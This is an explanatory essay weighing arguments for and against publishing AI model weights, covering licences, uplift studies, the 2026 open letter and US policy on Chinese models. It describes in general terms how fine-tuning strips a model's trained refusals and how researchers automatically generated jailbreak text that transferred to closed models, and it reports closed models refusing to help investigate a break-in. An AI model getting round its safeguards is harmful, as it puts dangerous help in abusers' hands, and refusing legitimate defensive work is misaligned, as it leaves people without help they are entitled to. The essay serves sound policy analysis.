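# Evaluating arguments for and against open release of AI model weights

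## Model weights and what happens when they are released

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns in training and uses to turn an input, such as a typed question, into an output. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, run and alter. Developers, governments and researchers disagree about whether it is wise to publish the weights of the most capable models. Supporters expect publication to help research, competition and privacy, while critics fear that it will give dangerous abilities to people whose access nobody can then revoke.

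### What weights are

A 2024 report by the NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, describes weights as numerical values that a model has learned in order to meet an objective set by its developers. In rough outline, the software that runs a language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. It then puts those numbers through a long series of calculations with the weights to produce a probability for every token that might come next. During training, the software compares these predictions with real text and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction, repeating this over trillions of tokens. Nobody writes the weights by hand, and a developer cannot simply look up the weight that holds a given fact or habit and delete it.

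Ergo, a model that Amazon published on 1 December 2026, has 1.1 trillion weights, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). At one byte per weight, they take up a little over a terabyte and fit on an ordinary external disk. Running a model of that size is much harder than storing it, because the weights have to be held in the fast memory of specialised processors. But training is the expensive part of making a model, and anyone who downloads the weights gets the result of that training without paying for it.

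### Using a service and downloading a model

A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through a service run by its developer or a licensed host. A user types a prompt on a website, or a program sends one through an API (application programming interface, a channel for software to exchange requests), and the company's servers send back an answer. Because every request passes through those servers, the company can filter it, record it, ban the account that sent it, or change the model overnight.

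An open-weight model is a model whose weights anyone may download, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. Users load the weights onto a computer they choose and run the model without the developer's involvement.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI offered its Kimi K3.1 Pro model first through its API and then as downloadable weights, all within a fortnight. On 23 October 2026, the model was available only through the API, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and Moonshot promised to release the full weights by 4 November (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). The weights then appeared on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Until then, Moonshot could have altered or withdrawn the model for every user, but afterwards it could do so only for customers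 of its own service.

Some people use open-weight models without handling the files. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between running such a model on the user's own hardware, on a general cloud service, and on a platform that specialises in hosting models. Where a model runs depends a good deal on its size. Among models of known size on Hugging Face, those with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of downloads and those with more than 100 billion for 1%, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Most of the models at the centre of the safety debate have more than 100 billion weights.

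### From closed models to open source

Several arrangements fall between a closed model and a fully open one. In the Harvard lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026), a researcher who helps build fully open models, reserves the term "open source" for releases that include the training data and code as well as the weights, so that outsiders can replicate the work.

| Form of access | What outsiders receive | Examples |
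|---|---|---|
| Closed | Answers through a service | Claude, GPT |
| Open weights, custom licence | The weights, with conditions on revenue, branding or use | Kimi K3, Llama 4, GLM-5.3 |
| Open weights, permissive licence | The weights, with freedom to alter, sell and pass them on | DeepSeek, gpt-oss, Gemma 4 |
| Partly open source | The weights and much of the training data | Nvidia's Nemotron |
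| Open source | Weights, training data and code | Pythia, OLMo, SmolLM |

Many people loosely call any downloadable model "open source". Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) analyzed sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data asked for by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition. A public consortium in Switzerland did publish the weights, data and training code for a national model, but that is unusual. Releasing only the weights does not provide all the scientific benefits of open source. Kapoor and colleagues point out that researchers need the training data to trace how a bias passes from the data into the model, or to check whether a high test score came from the model having seen the test in training.

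Licences add further conditions. A company with more than $20 million in revenue needs a separate agreement with Moonshot to sell access to Kimi K3, and the licence for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, requires a security review for companies above $10 billion. Lambert notes that courts have not tested many of these terms. They probably have some influence on large firms with lawyers and reputations to protect, but Kapoor and colleagues observe that malicious users can ignore them.

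The table leaves out some arrangements. A developer can give the weights only to vetted researchers, or release a model in stages, with pauses long enough for problems to show up before access widens. The NTIA describes both options, which people miss when they debate only whether to publish or withhold the weights.

### What follows from publishing the weights

Kapoor and colleagues list five properties that distinguish open-weight models from closed ones: broader access, greater scope for customisation, the ability to run and adapt the model locally, the developer's inability to withdraw access, and the developer's inability to monitor or moderate use. These properties describe what release makes possible, but separate evidence is needed to show how often people use each possibility and for what purpose.

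Access tends to be broad even when the developer meant to limit it. Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and by early March the weights had leaked online. Users still need some expertise and, for a large model, expensive hardware.

Users can customise a model in several ways. They can fine-tune it, which means training the finished model further on new examples, such as text in a language that the original data barely covered. They can also quantize it, which means storing its weights with less precision so that they take up less memory, prune it by removing some weights, or merge it with other models. According to the NTIA, these techniques typically require far less knowledge, money and computing power than training a model from scratch. Developers have used them to build more than 170,000 models on top of Alibaba's Qwen family alone, according to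 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's figures.

Users who run the model on their own machines do not have to send data to anyone. This matters in medicine and finance, where law or confidentiality may forbid sharing data. Amazon (2026) says one reason for publishing Ergo's weights is that customers want to use their own hardware and data. Researchers who have the weights can also study the model in ways that a service does not normally allow. They can record its internal calculations as it runs, change parts of it and observe the effects, or repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. Closed developers regularly retire old models, which Kapoor and colleagues say has undermined the reproducibility of research.

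The remaining two properties are limits on the developer's control. First, the developer cannot recall copies that people have already made. Hugging Face can take down a page, but users can share the files by other routes, and in 2023 the French company Mistral AI itself distributed its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. Second, the developer does not see what people ask the model unless it also runs the service they use. Some control may remain in practice. A specialised hosting platform knows which models it is running, so a developer can try to arrange monitoring with it. Very large models also tend to run in commercial data centres, which are easier to reach with legal demands than laptops are.

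The same property of open weights often creates both a benefit and a risk. The developer can't see how people use a model on their own hardware, so a hospital can use it without sending patient records to a vendor, and a fraudster can use it to write scam scripts without the developer seeing them. A proposal to preserve the first use and prevent the second therefore can't depend on the developer monitoring use.

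### Safeguards and fine-tuning

Some safeguards against misuse operate outside the model, such as filters that check requests and answers, monitoring for suspicious patterns, and account bans. These run on the company's servers and do not come with the download. A host can rebuild them around an open-weight model, but a private user is not obliged to.

A model's trained refusals are part of its weights, so they are included in the download. After the main training, developers train the model further on examples in which it declines harmful requests, which shifts the weights so that it declines similar requests later. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model in the same way, using examples in which it complies. This weakens or removes the refusals but leaves most of the model's knowledge in place, usually including what it needs to answer the requests it used to refuse. The NTIA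 adds that a person who has removed the safeguards can share the altered model, so later users don't need to know how to fine-tune.

Closed models have similar weaknesses. Users find "jailbreaks", which are phrasings that get around a refusal, and some companies let customers fine-tune closed models through an API, which can also weaken refusals. Unlike the developer of an open model, the developer of a closed model can then correct the fault for everyone or block the offending user, at least in theory, as Kapoor and colleagues note. In practice, a company that monitors poorly gets little benefit from being able to intervene.

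Some developers try to limit a model's harmful abilities before releasing it. Moonshot says it cut hacking-related data before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Removing a model's refusals will not uncover an ability it never learned. But fine-tuning can add abilities as well as remove refusals, so the protection depends on how hard it is for someone else to teach the model what the developer left out. Only tests on the released model, not the developer's statement about its data, can show how hard that is.

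### Three decisions that people confuse

As of late 2026, Chinese companies, including Moonshot (Kimi), Zhipu (GLM), Alibaba (Qwen) and DeepSeek, publish most of the strongest open-weight models. Other publishers include Amazon, Nvidia, Meta and the start-up Thinking Machines Lab in the United States, and Mistral in France. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (3 December 2026), Raschka ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models and Ergo first among American ones, and placed both some months behind the best closed models.

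That line-up is one reason arguments about release so easily become arguments about China. At least three decisions are involved, and different people make them.

A developer decides whether to publish one particular model, a choice Moonshot faced with Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon with Ergo. The evidence that matters is mostly about that model, such as its results in tests of dangerous abilities and what people could already do with earlier models. Deciding to publish one model does not settle whether to publish the next, since a company can still hold back a stronger one later.

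Evidence that one model is dangerous does not settle whether a government should restrict a whole class of models, because a rule also needs a workable boundary and some effect on publishers abroad. Chow (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, reports that these and other American companies signed an open letter in July 2026 against "premature restrictions", which they said would undermine competition and drive users to Chinese systems. Washington debated a ban that summer and decided against it, according to Mozilla. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right points in the chain, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights.

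In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) accepts that open-weight models pose special safety problems but calls a ban a mistake because Chinese models would keep spreading anyway. Hedlin wants the US government to fund safer American models instead. If this reasoning is right, it is a strong argument against a ban, but it doesn't give a laboratory a reason to release a model with a worrying test result.

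The last of the three decisions is whether firms and public bodies may use open models from abroad, and on what terms. In November 2026 US officials were discussing a rule that would make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), which carries Reuters reporting. Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Qwen, was one such company. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), citing Axios, reports that officials had earlier considered procurement restrictions and security warnings, and that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would block American access to their technology without a licence. The department had listed none of them by mid-October 2026, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight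 Models* (2026).

Rules of this kind address commercial dependence and trust in a foreign supplier. They do little about misuse, because a criminal who has downloaded Qwen will not disclose using it. Worries about a Chinese online service apply only partly to downloaded weights. A firm that runs Qwen on its own servers sends no customer data to Alibaba, but it still relies on weights whose training it cannot check. A government could also forbid its own agencies to run Kimi without restricting what American laboratories publish.

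## What an argument about release has to state

Even people who agree on which of these decisions they are discussing can misunderstand one another. Kapoor and colleagues attribute the dispute to imprecise claims about how open models affect society. One of their examples is a 2023 study in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) examined what open language models could tell someone who wanted to make a biological weapon, then urged policymakers to prevent the spread of model weights. The researchers did not check how much of the same information was already on the web. When researchers at RAND and OpenAI made that comparison, participants with a language model did not do significantly better than participants with only the internet. The MIT team skipped several steps between its evidence about what a model can produce and its conclusion about what governments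 should do.

Kapoor and colleagues blame the trouble on vague claims, poor evidence and philosophical differences that they doubt anyone will resolve. They checked seven studies of misuse against their six-step framework for judging marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what closed models, earlier open models and other technology already cause. Six of the studies were incomplete. Those six could still be correct, but none of them is enough on its own to show that publishing weights makes society less safe.

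### Five kinds of claim

The debate mixes up five kinds of claim: what a model can do (capability), how much better people do a task with it (uplift), how much harm follows (harm), whether the harm exceeds the benefit (net effect), and what somebody should therefore do (policy). The table gives an example of each for one worry, that fraudsters will use a model to write scam messages.

| Kind of claim | Example | What it leaves open |
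|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model can write a convincing scam message | Whether fraudsters could do as well without it |
| Uplift | Fraudsters write more convincing messages with the model than with their other tools | Whether victims lose more money |
| Harm | Victims lose more money because of the release | Whether the benefits of the release are worth more than the losses |
| Net effect | The losses outweigh the benefits | Whether any available policy would do better |
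| Policy | The developer should withhold the weights | For how long, and who may still have access |

Arguments for release have the same stages. A model that can translate medical leaflets helps patients only if clinics use it to produce more or better translations than before, and patients read them.

A capability evaluation, which is a test of what a model can do under set conditions, supports a claim about capability and no more. To get from there to uplift, somebody has to watch people use the model and compare them with people who lack it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend scoring people who have only ordinary tools such as web search, the model working alone, and people working with the model. They define uplift as a ratio:

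U = (performance of people with the model) ÷ (performance of people without it)

A value of 1 means that the model made no difference, and a value of 5 means that people did five times as well with it. If people cannot do the task at all without the model, the denominator is zero and the ratio becomes infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has given people a wholly new ability. The model's score when working alone, which is not part of the formula, shows whether people added anything or simply passed on the model's answer. Safety testers rarely collect all three scores. Red teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful answers out of a model, usually stops once a harmful answer appears.

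The difference between capability and uplift can be very large, even in a harmless task. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what to do. The language models, working alone, named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, and were outperformed by the control group, who mostly searched the web or relied on what they knew. This was partly because users left out information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message contained only some of the necessary details. The models also suggested correct conditions that users then didn't include in their answers. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. Models that carry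 out whole tasks with little supervision should narrow the gap further, because they depend less on the user. Even then, showing uplift requires a comparison with the user's other tools.

Uplift also depends on what the researchers measure, so quoting only one result can make the models look either alarming or useless. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to language models raised novices' accuracy on biology tasks done at a computer from about 5% to over 17%, so U was more than 3. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested novices in a physical laboratory. There, 5.2% of those with models completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, so U was about 0.8. So few people finished, however, that a modest benefit remains possible.

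The word "uplift" causes confusion because it is used in conflicting ways. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), RAND researchers use it to mean any improvement in human performance, the UK's AI safety institute uses it to mean help for people with harmful aims, and OpenAI has used it to mean one model version outperforming another.

To get from uplift to harm, an argument has to follow what people do with their new ability. A rough way to think about it is

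expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × damage per success

and a release can change any of the three. Suppose, with invented figures, that fraudsters send 100,000 messages a year, one in 1,000 succeeds, and each success costs a victim $2,000. The yearly loss is $200,000. A model that doubles the success rate adds another $200,000, unless spam filters improve enough to cancel the gain. A model that leaves the messages no more convincing but lets fraudsters send ten times as many adds $1.8 million, and an experiment that only graded the messages would miss it entirely. Uplift on one measure is therefore neither enough for harm nor always necessary.

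Other obstacles can keep a model's real ability from doing much damage. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Lambert recalls that many people expected the risk of disinformation to make models unacceptable to release somewhere between GPT-2 and GPT-4. That did not happen when they expected, because factors other than model ability limited the spread of disinformation.

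Proof of harm still doesn't establish the net effect of a release, which also depends on how much good it does and how one compares the two. The comparison requires judgement as well as measurement, because the people who gain are often not the people who lose. A cheaper service for thousands of firms does not automatically make up for a smaller number of people losing their savings. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework offers no method for trading benefits against risks and does not examine what society loses when a developer withholds a model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the open-model developer Zhipu (Z.AI), lists many benefits but says that these "do not by themselves determine" whether a developer should release a given model.

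Knowing whether publishing a model would do more good than harm is not enough to choose a policy. A ban may fail or do more harm than it prevents, even if publishing would be harmful on balance. And if publishing would be beneficial, releasing the model more slowly might be better still. Tse and colleagues describe how Zhipu first had vetted security partners test GLM-5.3, then offered wider access through a service, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

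### Seven tests for an argument

Each of the tests below guards against one of the gaps just described, or against a habit that makes an argument impossible to check.

1. Name the model and the decision. Results for one model may not hold for the next, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises readers to treat a single study as evidence about one particular combination of model, users and task. Often nobody has suitable evidence about the model in question. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026 and found that only one met all four evaluation practices they propose, while most met none.

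2. Name the baseline, which is the situation without the release. The same model can look dangerous beside a search engine and unremarkable beside a rival that anyone can already download. According to Tse and colleagues, most evaluations still make no systematic comparison of this kind.

3. Describe the path to harm or benefit, including who acts and with what resources. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources close to those of a model developer. Lambert makes a similar point about very large models, which far fewer people can run than can download. But the groups affect one another, because less skilled users can run altered models that more skilled ones share. A precise path also keeps different threats apart. Kapoor and colleagues complain that writers on "cybersecurity risk" often lump together finding flaws in software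 and writing malicious programs, which need separate analysis.

4. Give sizes and a degree of confidence. "Could" covers both a one-in-three chance and a one-in-a-billion chance, so nobody can weigh a risk or benefit described only by that word. Ratios need their starting points too: a rise from 10% to 50% and a rise from 0.01% to 0.05% are both fivefold. Negative findings call for the same care, because a small study can easily miss a real effect. Vaccaro and colleagues want studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter, and would let researchers claim safety only if the data rule out anything beyond a limit set in advance.

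5. Say what would count against the conclusion. Otherwise, a critic of release can treat every quiet year as luck, and a supporter can treat every incident as something that would have happened anyway. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) asks researchers and policymakers to stay open to evidence both for and against large risks. That is easier for someone who has written down beforehand which result would change their mind.

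6. Count the costs of the preferred policy. Restriction may leave users with fewer suppliers and researchers with less to study. Publication removes the option of withdrawing the model later, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that small increases in risk from successive releases can add up even if each looks acceptable. Somebody also has to pay for open models. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, points out that open-source software runs largely on donated labour, whereas training a model takes costly hardware and energy.

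7. Apply the same standard to both sides. People tend to ask for measurements from their opponents and accept stories from their allies. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, thinks self-interest has kept the debate shallow in every camp: closed laboratories have valuations to protect, chip makers gain from having many customers, and academics depend on open models for their research. An interest is a good reason to check someone's evidence, but it does not show that the evidence is wrong. The same goes for emotive wording, which a careful reader can strip out before judging what is left.

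### Why benefits need evidence too

Supporters of release often treat its benefits as established and its risks as speculative. *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate*, a paper from the US policy institute American Action Forum, asks policymakers to weigh risks that are "in some cases speculative" against the "demonstrated benefits" of openness. One figure it offers is a saving of $24.8 billion in 2025. That number comes from a study estimating what consumers and businesses could have saved if demand had shifted from closed models to open ones. The estimate may be reasonable, but it is based on a hypothetical scenario, and critics of release produce estimates of that kind too. If customers stayed with closed models because those models did the work better, the saving from switching would have been smaller.

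American Action Forum reports that the telecommunications company AT&T has replaced closed models with open ones for some of its work, and that AT&T credits the change with lower costs and more control over its data. This is evidence that one large firm benefited, by its own account, but it does not show how much the economy as a whole gains. Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 that the size of these economic benefits was "largely undocumented".

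Each benefit of open release might also fail to appear under some conditions. Published weights let outsiders audit a model, but nobody has to do it. Free models make it easier for application developers to compete, though the market for the specialised chips the models run on stays as concentrated as before. Innovators can adapt an open model to unusual purposes, but its original developer doesn't get the records of everyday use that help closed companies improve their products. Showing that a capability will lead to a real benefit therefore takes the same kind of evidence as showing that it will lead to harm.

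An argument about release has to give reasons to expect the benefit or harm it describes. Otherwise, a supporter could establish a benefit just by describing it, a critic could establish a catastrophe the same way, and the decision would go to whoever was better at imagining outcomes.

Some benefits of open release are hard to measure, and the dispersal of power is probably the most important of them. A closed developer decides alone what its model will and won't do for everyone who uses it. Kapoor and colleagues argue that people who can alter the weights can set those limits for themselves, which matters more as institutions come to rely on AI. Tse and colleagues add that open models give smaller countries and laboratories some ability to evaluate and govern the technology. Nobody has a convincing estimate of what this is worth, but leaving it out of the argument amounts to giving it a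 value of zero, which is almost certainly a bad estimate. Like insurance, dispersed power may show its value only when a dominant company or government abuses its position. The rare disasters cited against release are hard to estimate for the same reason, so anyone who excludes one for lack of data should exclude both.

Supporters of open release can clearly describe a benefit that is hard to measure, such as the spread of power. They could say how many organisations can run a capable model without a supplier's permission, whether customers have switched when a supplier withdrew a product, and whether the altered versions people make differ much from the original. Such evidence may also weaken the claim. Artzi suspects that state support helps to sustain China's open-model laboratories. If so, publication spreads power among users but leaves them dependent on a few producers, and on the government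 behind them, for the next model.

### Two arguments taken apart

The two short arguments below are invented, though both have close relatives in the debate.

> Openness makes software safer, because anyone can find the flaws and fix them. So developers should publish their weights.

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is the full text of the July 2026 letter against "premature restrictions", signed by more than a hundred companies. The signatories hold that open-source software showed that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity", and that AI safety may likewise depend on letting more people test models. They also admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks".

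The short version of the argument leaves out several things. Programmers can read source code line by line, but nobody can read a list of weights that way, so access to the weights does not guarantee that anyone will find a model's faults. A fix must also reach the people who run the model. People usually want to repair a security hole in their software because it endangers them, but someone who uses a model for fraud does not want a version that refuses more reliably, and can keep the old copy. The argument should therefore state what kind of safety it means, since openness might make a model more reliable for honest users without making it any harder to misuse. Finally, the argument is not limited to particular models, so it would justify publishing every model, however dangerous.

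A stronger version might run as follows, with invented facts.

> The developer should publish the weights of model M this month instead of offering M only through a service. Even after testers removed M's refusals and trained it further for hacking, it did slightly worse than a model anyone can already download, so attackers would gain little. Honest users would gain more. In a trial, researchers who had the weights found 40 faults that researchers using only the service had missed, and the main hosting companies have agreed to install the fixes. Giving the weights only to vetted researchers would provide part of this benefit but shut out hospitals that need to run M on their own machines. Nobody can recall the weights once they are published, and we think there is about a one in ten chance that publishing them does more harm than good. We would change our minds if a skilled team made M clearly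 better at hacking than the existing model.

A critic can now dispute specific points, such as whether the testers tried hard enough or whether the 40 faults mattered. The argument against release needs at least as much work to become this specific.

> Criminals could use this model, so the government should ban it.

The claim that criminals "could use" a model is a weak claim about capability, since they could also use a spreadsheet. An argument for a ban that rests on this claim leaves out which crime is meant, how much better criminals would do with the model than with their present tools, whether more victims would suffer, and what honest users would lose. It also leaves out whom the ban would bind. Rules against publishing the weights, hosting them and using them would affect different people.

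That omission matters in practice. In July 2026, after reports that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that a ban would do nothing about cyberattacks or biological attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He also thinks that open-weight models may well be riskier than closed ones, and wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. So a person can accept most of the claim about harm and still reject the ban. Amodei's opposition is more notable because Anthropic sells closed models and competes with the Chinese laboratories, though his reasoning doesn't depend on who offers it.

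The strongest version drops the ban on use and aims at publication.

> The government should forbid anyone to publish the weights of model N for the next twelve months. In a trial, people with moderate hacking experience broke into two to four times as many test networks when using N with its refusals removed as when using the best model that anyone can already download. Many criminal groups can afford to run N, and small organisations often take months to repair known weaknesses. During the delay, the developer would give vetted security teams access so that they could find and repair those weaknesses first. Researchers and firms would lose a year of running N on their own hardware, which we think is a real but smaller harm. We are about 70% confident that the delay would do more good than harm. We would withdraw the proposal if a second trial did not find this difference, or if a foreign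 developer published an equally capable model.

Confidence is lower here than in the argument for publishing M because this argument depends on more uncertain steps, including how fast defenders work and what publishers abroad do. Unlike "publish" and "ban it", the two rebuilt arguments are compatible. Someone could consistently support publishing M and delaying N, because M is slightly weaker than what people can already download and N is much stronger.

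## The case for open release

Supporters of open release made their most prominent case in July 2026, after a Chinese model alarmed officials in Washington. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, on 16 July in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*. Moonshot said K3 trailed the two strongest closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but consistently beat every other model in its tests, according to 杨 (2026) in *月之暗面开源 Kimi K3 模型，2.8 万亿参数*. People were arguing about the model before anyone could download it, since Moonshot didn't release the weights until 27 July, as Chang (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*.

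### A possible ban and an open letter

The launch revived an effort within the US government to stop American companies from using Chinese open models, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). Officials who feared stifling innovation had blocked several such plans the year before. One would have let American companies host a Chinese model only if they guaranteed its security and accepted liability for any breach. Purchasing rules and public pressure could also make companies give up the models without an outright ban. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition".

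Within days, a test weakened the security argument against K3 in particular. On 23 July, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that K3 was significantly worse at hacking than other leading models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The White House meanwhile defended open-weight models in general but accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

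Twenty-five companies and groups, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Mistral, published "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", the letter against "premature restrictions", on 24 July. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the leading sellers of closed models, had not signed. OpenAI and Google signed over the weekend, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reports. By the following Tuesday, the copy on Nvidia's servers had 77 names, but not Amazon's, according to ComplexDiscovery. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, gave the total as 235 on 2 August, and a day later Microsoft put it at more than 270. Microsoft's page lists 273 names, including Amazon and SpaceX but not Anthropic. The number of signatories does not make the letter's arguments any better,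 and many of them sell chips, hosting or software that open models make more valuable.

In early August the White House completed a voluntary scheme that lets companies submit closed models for government review before release. The scheme explicitly places no restriction on open models after their release, but it left the question of Chinese models unresolved, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

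### What the signatories claim

The signatories do not mention China or Moonshot, as Shepard (2026) notes in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*. They also cite no study, measurement or named case about AI. The table sorts their main arguments by the kinds of claim described earlier, with "benefit" as the counterpart of harm.

| Argument | What the signatories say | Kind of claim | Evidence in the letter |
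|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Organisations can build on advanced models without training their own or paying top prices for every task | Capability | None, though much of it follows from having the weights |
| Competition | Rivalry among developers, cloud companies and chip makers lowers costs and spreads the gains | Benefit | None |
| Customer control | Organisations can keep their data, adapt the model and avoid depending on one supplier | Capability | None, though much of it follows from having the weights |
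| Defence | Defenders need models comparable to those that attackers use | Uplift | None |
| Outside scrutiny | Many teams can find weaknesses and develop safeguards | Capability, then benefit | The history of open-source software |
| Single points of failure | Relying on a few closed models makes a breach or fault more damaging | Harm from the alternative | None |

The arguments about access and customer control are the most secure, because they depend least on how other people behave. A company that holds a copy of the weights can adapt the model and keep using it after the supplier has stopped offering it. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that a model running inside a vehicle or a rescue drone avoids the delay of sending data to a distant server and keeps working when the connection fails. But a drone cannot carry the hardware needed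 to run a model with 2.8 trillion weights, so this benefit of running locally supports publishing small models, which few people want to restrict, much more than publishing the next model like K3.

The competition argument depends on evidence about markets. Michele Catasta, the president of Replit, which builds products on other companies' models and signed the letter, said that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure" (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). That is plausible, since customers with an alternative can bargain. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) provides some of the best data, covering 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models on Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. Google, Meta and OpenAI lost much of their share of downloads while Chinese developers gained, and DeepSeek and Qwen may be becoming the new dominant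 suppliers. The leaders of this market can evidently change within a few years. However, the data cover only downloads of open models, so they do not show whether closed companies lost customers or cut prices. An essay in Tech Policy Press describes the effect of open models on market power as more uncertain than either side admits, and the download figures do not contradict that view.

To support the defence argument, the signatories would have to show that defenders gain more than attackers. Hugging Face supplied one real example that July, when closed models refused to do much of the work of investigating a break-in and an open model did it instead. Dario Amodei, who did not sign, replied that broad access might just as easily favour attackers.

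A closed model can be a single point of failure because customers may lose access to it for reasons that have nothing to do with them. In June 2026, the US government effectively forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market, citing security concerns, as Forlini recounts. Fable was back in use by the time of the Hugging Face investigation, but a downloaded model would have kept running throughout. But open models can create a shared weakness too. A flaw in a widely adapted model such as Qwen may persist in many of the versions people have built on it, and nobody can correct them all.

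The signatories concede "real and distinct risks", namely the developer's loss of control and the difficulty of tracing or reversing altered versions. They still argue that governments should not prohibit open weights, and that protections should respond to "real and demonstrated harms". This position concerns government policy, so someone could sign the letter and still want a developer to hold back a particular model. The word "premature" also leaves room for later restrictions, but the signatories do not say what evidence would justify them.

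### Research that needs no permission

Outsiders can already prompt closed models through a service, so the argument that open release allows more scrutiny depends on what they can learn only from the weights. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) sorts safety research by the access it requires. Researchers can often measure what a model can do just by prompting it. Studying how to make a model follow people's intentions usually requires fine-tuning it. Some companies allow this through an API, but researchers complain that the companies tell them too little about the underlying model. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's answers from its internal calculations, requires the weights or something very close to them. Even with the weights, many researchers outside the large companies lack the computing power to run the biggest models, and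 few university groups could run K3 comfortably.

A developer can meet some of these needs without publishing the weights. It can let selected researchers download them, or build a service that exposes more of the model's workings. Seger and colleagues recommend such arrangements when a model might be very dangerous, but they also describe the weaknesses. The company chooses who gets access, and may prefer researchers who suit its commercial interests or are unlikely to embarrass it. Even independent researchers can study only what their permissions allow. They may not know which permissions to ask for, and the company has little reason to tell them. Publishing the weights removes this problem, because nobody then needs the developer's consent to study the model. An independent body that decided who got access would also reduce the problem, if governments set one up and gave it real authority.

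Seger and colleagues describe a case in which researchers used two open models to automatically develop text that overcame the models' trained refusals. The same text also worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Outsiders had found a weakness in commercial products by studying models that anyone could download, which showed that attackers could do the same. The episode supports the claim that open weights make research possible, but it doesn't show whether researchers or attackers benefit more.

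The number of people looking may matter less than the letter implies. OpenAI invited the public to report safety problems in ChatGPT and received more than 1,500 submissions. It learned about common methods of attack, but found few problems that its own testers had not already noticed. Participants could see only the model's answers, so they might have found more new problems with access to the weights. Testing this by having equally skilled groups examine the same model with and without its weights would provide better evidence for this argument than anything in the letter.

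### The comparison with open-source software

The signatories begin with the programmers of the 1980s who challenged the belief that software would advance only if companies kept tight control of their code. Software that outsiders can read and change now supports most of the internet. David Siegel, co-founder of the investment firm Two Sigma, draws the same comparison in Fortune (2026). He argues that openness proved better than secrecy at making software secure, and that a generation of engineers learned their trade from open code, whereas a locked system "teaches almost no one".

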